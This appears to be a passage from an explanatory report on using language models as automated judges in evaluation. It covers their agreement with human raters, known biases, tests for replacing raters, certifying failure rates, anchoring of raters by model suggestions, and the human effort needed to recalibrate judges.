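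*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation with a newer model, Qwen3-32B. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the model's ranking of outputs matched people's. τ was 0.33 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies and 0.03 for whether programmers accepted a suggested edit. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.33 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is enough to save about a quarter of the human judgements of helpfulness, but the model would save almost none for code edits.

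### Biases towards particular models

Automated judges also have biases that can change a ranking. Studies that Dorner and colleagues review found that models tend to favour their own outputs, longer answers and answers with lists, and to change their choice when the options are reordered. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, used one leading model as a judge and reports that it showed the biases known from earlier research.

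Evaluators can reduce order bias by showing the automated judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the verdicts. They can also adjust for response length, but these corrections don't remove unknown biases. Evaluators can use a random sample of human judgements to correct the average effect of all biases, known and unknown, if they estimate a separate correction for each model.

Suppose a judge overrates model A, from its own family, by eight points and model B by three. If the evaluator combines the samples and subtracts the average bias of 5.5 points from both scores, A ends up 2.5 points too high and B 2.5 points too low. This inflates A's score relative to B's by five points, which could put A ahead even if B is better.

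### Testing whether a judge can replace raters

Some evaluators want to stop using human raters once an automated judge has passed a test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether that rater or the judge agrees better with the remaining raters.

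Suppose the judge agrees with the other raters better than the first rater does on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge is then five percentage points behind. The test allows it to be somewhat worse than a person because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 points when the raters are crowd workers, 15 when they are skilled raters and 20 when they are experts. The judge counts as beating a rater if it is behind by significantly less than the allowance. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for testing several of them.

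The judge in the example beats the rater with an allowance of 20 points (p ≈ 0.006) but not with 10 (p ≈ 0.2). The same results could therefore justify replacing experts but not crowd workers. That makes sense for saving money, but a worse judge often does the most harm in expert work. Evaluators should choose the allowance based on the harm a wrong verdict would do as well as the cost of a rater.

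Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With suitable prompts, at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' replies, although it had only 120 items. Success also varied within datasets. All the models that could read images passed on colour-related features of skin lesions but struggled with shape.

A judge that passes the test agrees with the group of human raters about as well as one of its members would, within the test's allowance. But it may share the group's mistakes, and it may favour some models over others. The test is therefore better suited to approving judges for labelling data than for ranking closely matched models. It is also harder to pass when raters disagree, which is common for open-ended answers.

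### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

A developer may also want to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human sample to estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it wrongly flags good outputs. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of good outputs. A model exactly at the limit would have this share of its outputs flagged:

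5% + (90% − 5%) × 10% = 13.5%

To pass, the model needs a flagged share far enough below 13.5% to make chance an unlikely explanation. The margin also has to cover uncertainty about the judge's two error rates. With 500 human judgements and 10,000 automated ones, and a 5% risk of approving a model exactly at the limit, several approaches compare as follows:

| Method | Highest estimated failure rate that passes |
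| --- | --- |
| Human judgements alone | 7.8% |
| Judge with estimated error rates | 7.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.5% |
| Judge with exactly known error rates | 9.3% |

Using the judge with estimated error rates barely improves on using people alone, because those rates have to be estimated from a human sample with only about 50 failures and 450 good outputs. *Noisy but Valid* calls the loss from not knowing the error rates the "oracle gap". Its method is somewhat less precise than prediction-powered inference, but it shows developers what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps them choose a better one.

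*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let those rates differ between groups of outputs. That would help when a judge is reliable on short answers but not on long ones.

### When raters see the judge's suggestions

Evaluators can also ask people to review labels suggested by a model instead of labelling from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. Most of the workers tagged quotes from community discussions about health and vaccines in New York with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

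| New York quotes | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The 0.79 figure is for suggestions shown in plain text, while the other rows cover all three display formats.

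People who saw suggestions may have taken longer because they also had to rate them, but the experiment gives no evidence that suggestions saved time. They seemed to keep paying attention, since they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, and they felt more confident.

With plain-text suggestions, the majority found 19 quotes in which people based their decision on data, compared with only four without suggestions. The two counts could have led a health department to quite different conclusions about why people get vaccinated.

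GPT-4's own labels did not change, so the rise in its measured accuracy came entirely from people adopting its suggestions. This doesn't prove that the unassisted labels were better, because the task was subjective and the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be harder to sway than crowd workers. But an evaluator can't measure a model's accuracy fairly with labels that the model has influenced.

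The same influence would undermine prediction-powered inference. In the earlier example, people and the judge disagreed on 56 of 400 replies. If people see the judge's verdict first and adopt it in half of these cases, they accept 76% of the sample instead of 72%. The judge then looks four points too generous instead of eight, and the corrected estimate rises from 73% to 77%. The correlation also rises, from 0.63 to 0.80, so the judge appears to save 64% of the human judgements instead of 40%. To avoid this, people have to label the sample before they see the judge's verdicts.

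### The cost of calibrating again

A correction for one model can't safely be reused for the next, because the judge may be biased differently towards each. Checking whether the old correction still holds can take more human judgements than making a new one. If judgements vary as much as in the example, detecting a five-point change in the judge's bias with 80% power would take about 840 human judgements for each model, while the original sample had 400.

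A judge can also become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, examine how well specially trained judges perform as the models they assess change. Scores from an old judge and its replacement may not be comparable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warned in 2023 that changing the judge was likely to affect scores for single answers more than pairwise verdicts.

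New tasks need human judgements too. Ryan and colleagues needed about 80 pieces of human feedback per task to build an automated measure from existing metrics and new criteria. Eighty judgements are enough to choose the criteria but too few to correct a score precisely, because an estimate of the eight-point bias in the example would have a margin of error of about eight points.

If a developer released a model every 68 days, the recent pace for leading Claude models, and compared each one with its predecessor, it would make about 5.4 comparisons a year. Detecting a five-point edge each time would take about 4,200 human judgements a year, or about 2,150 with an automated judge whose correlation with people is 0.7. At an hour per judgement, the automated judge would save over 2,000 hours a year, but the remaining work would occupy one person full-time.

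The developer also has to find suitable people each time. *EuroExec* warns that adding newer models to its test will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts may apply different standards, so they also have to judge some of the old outputs.
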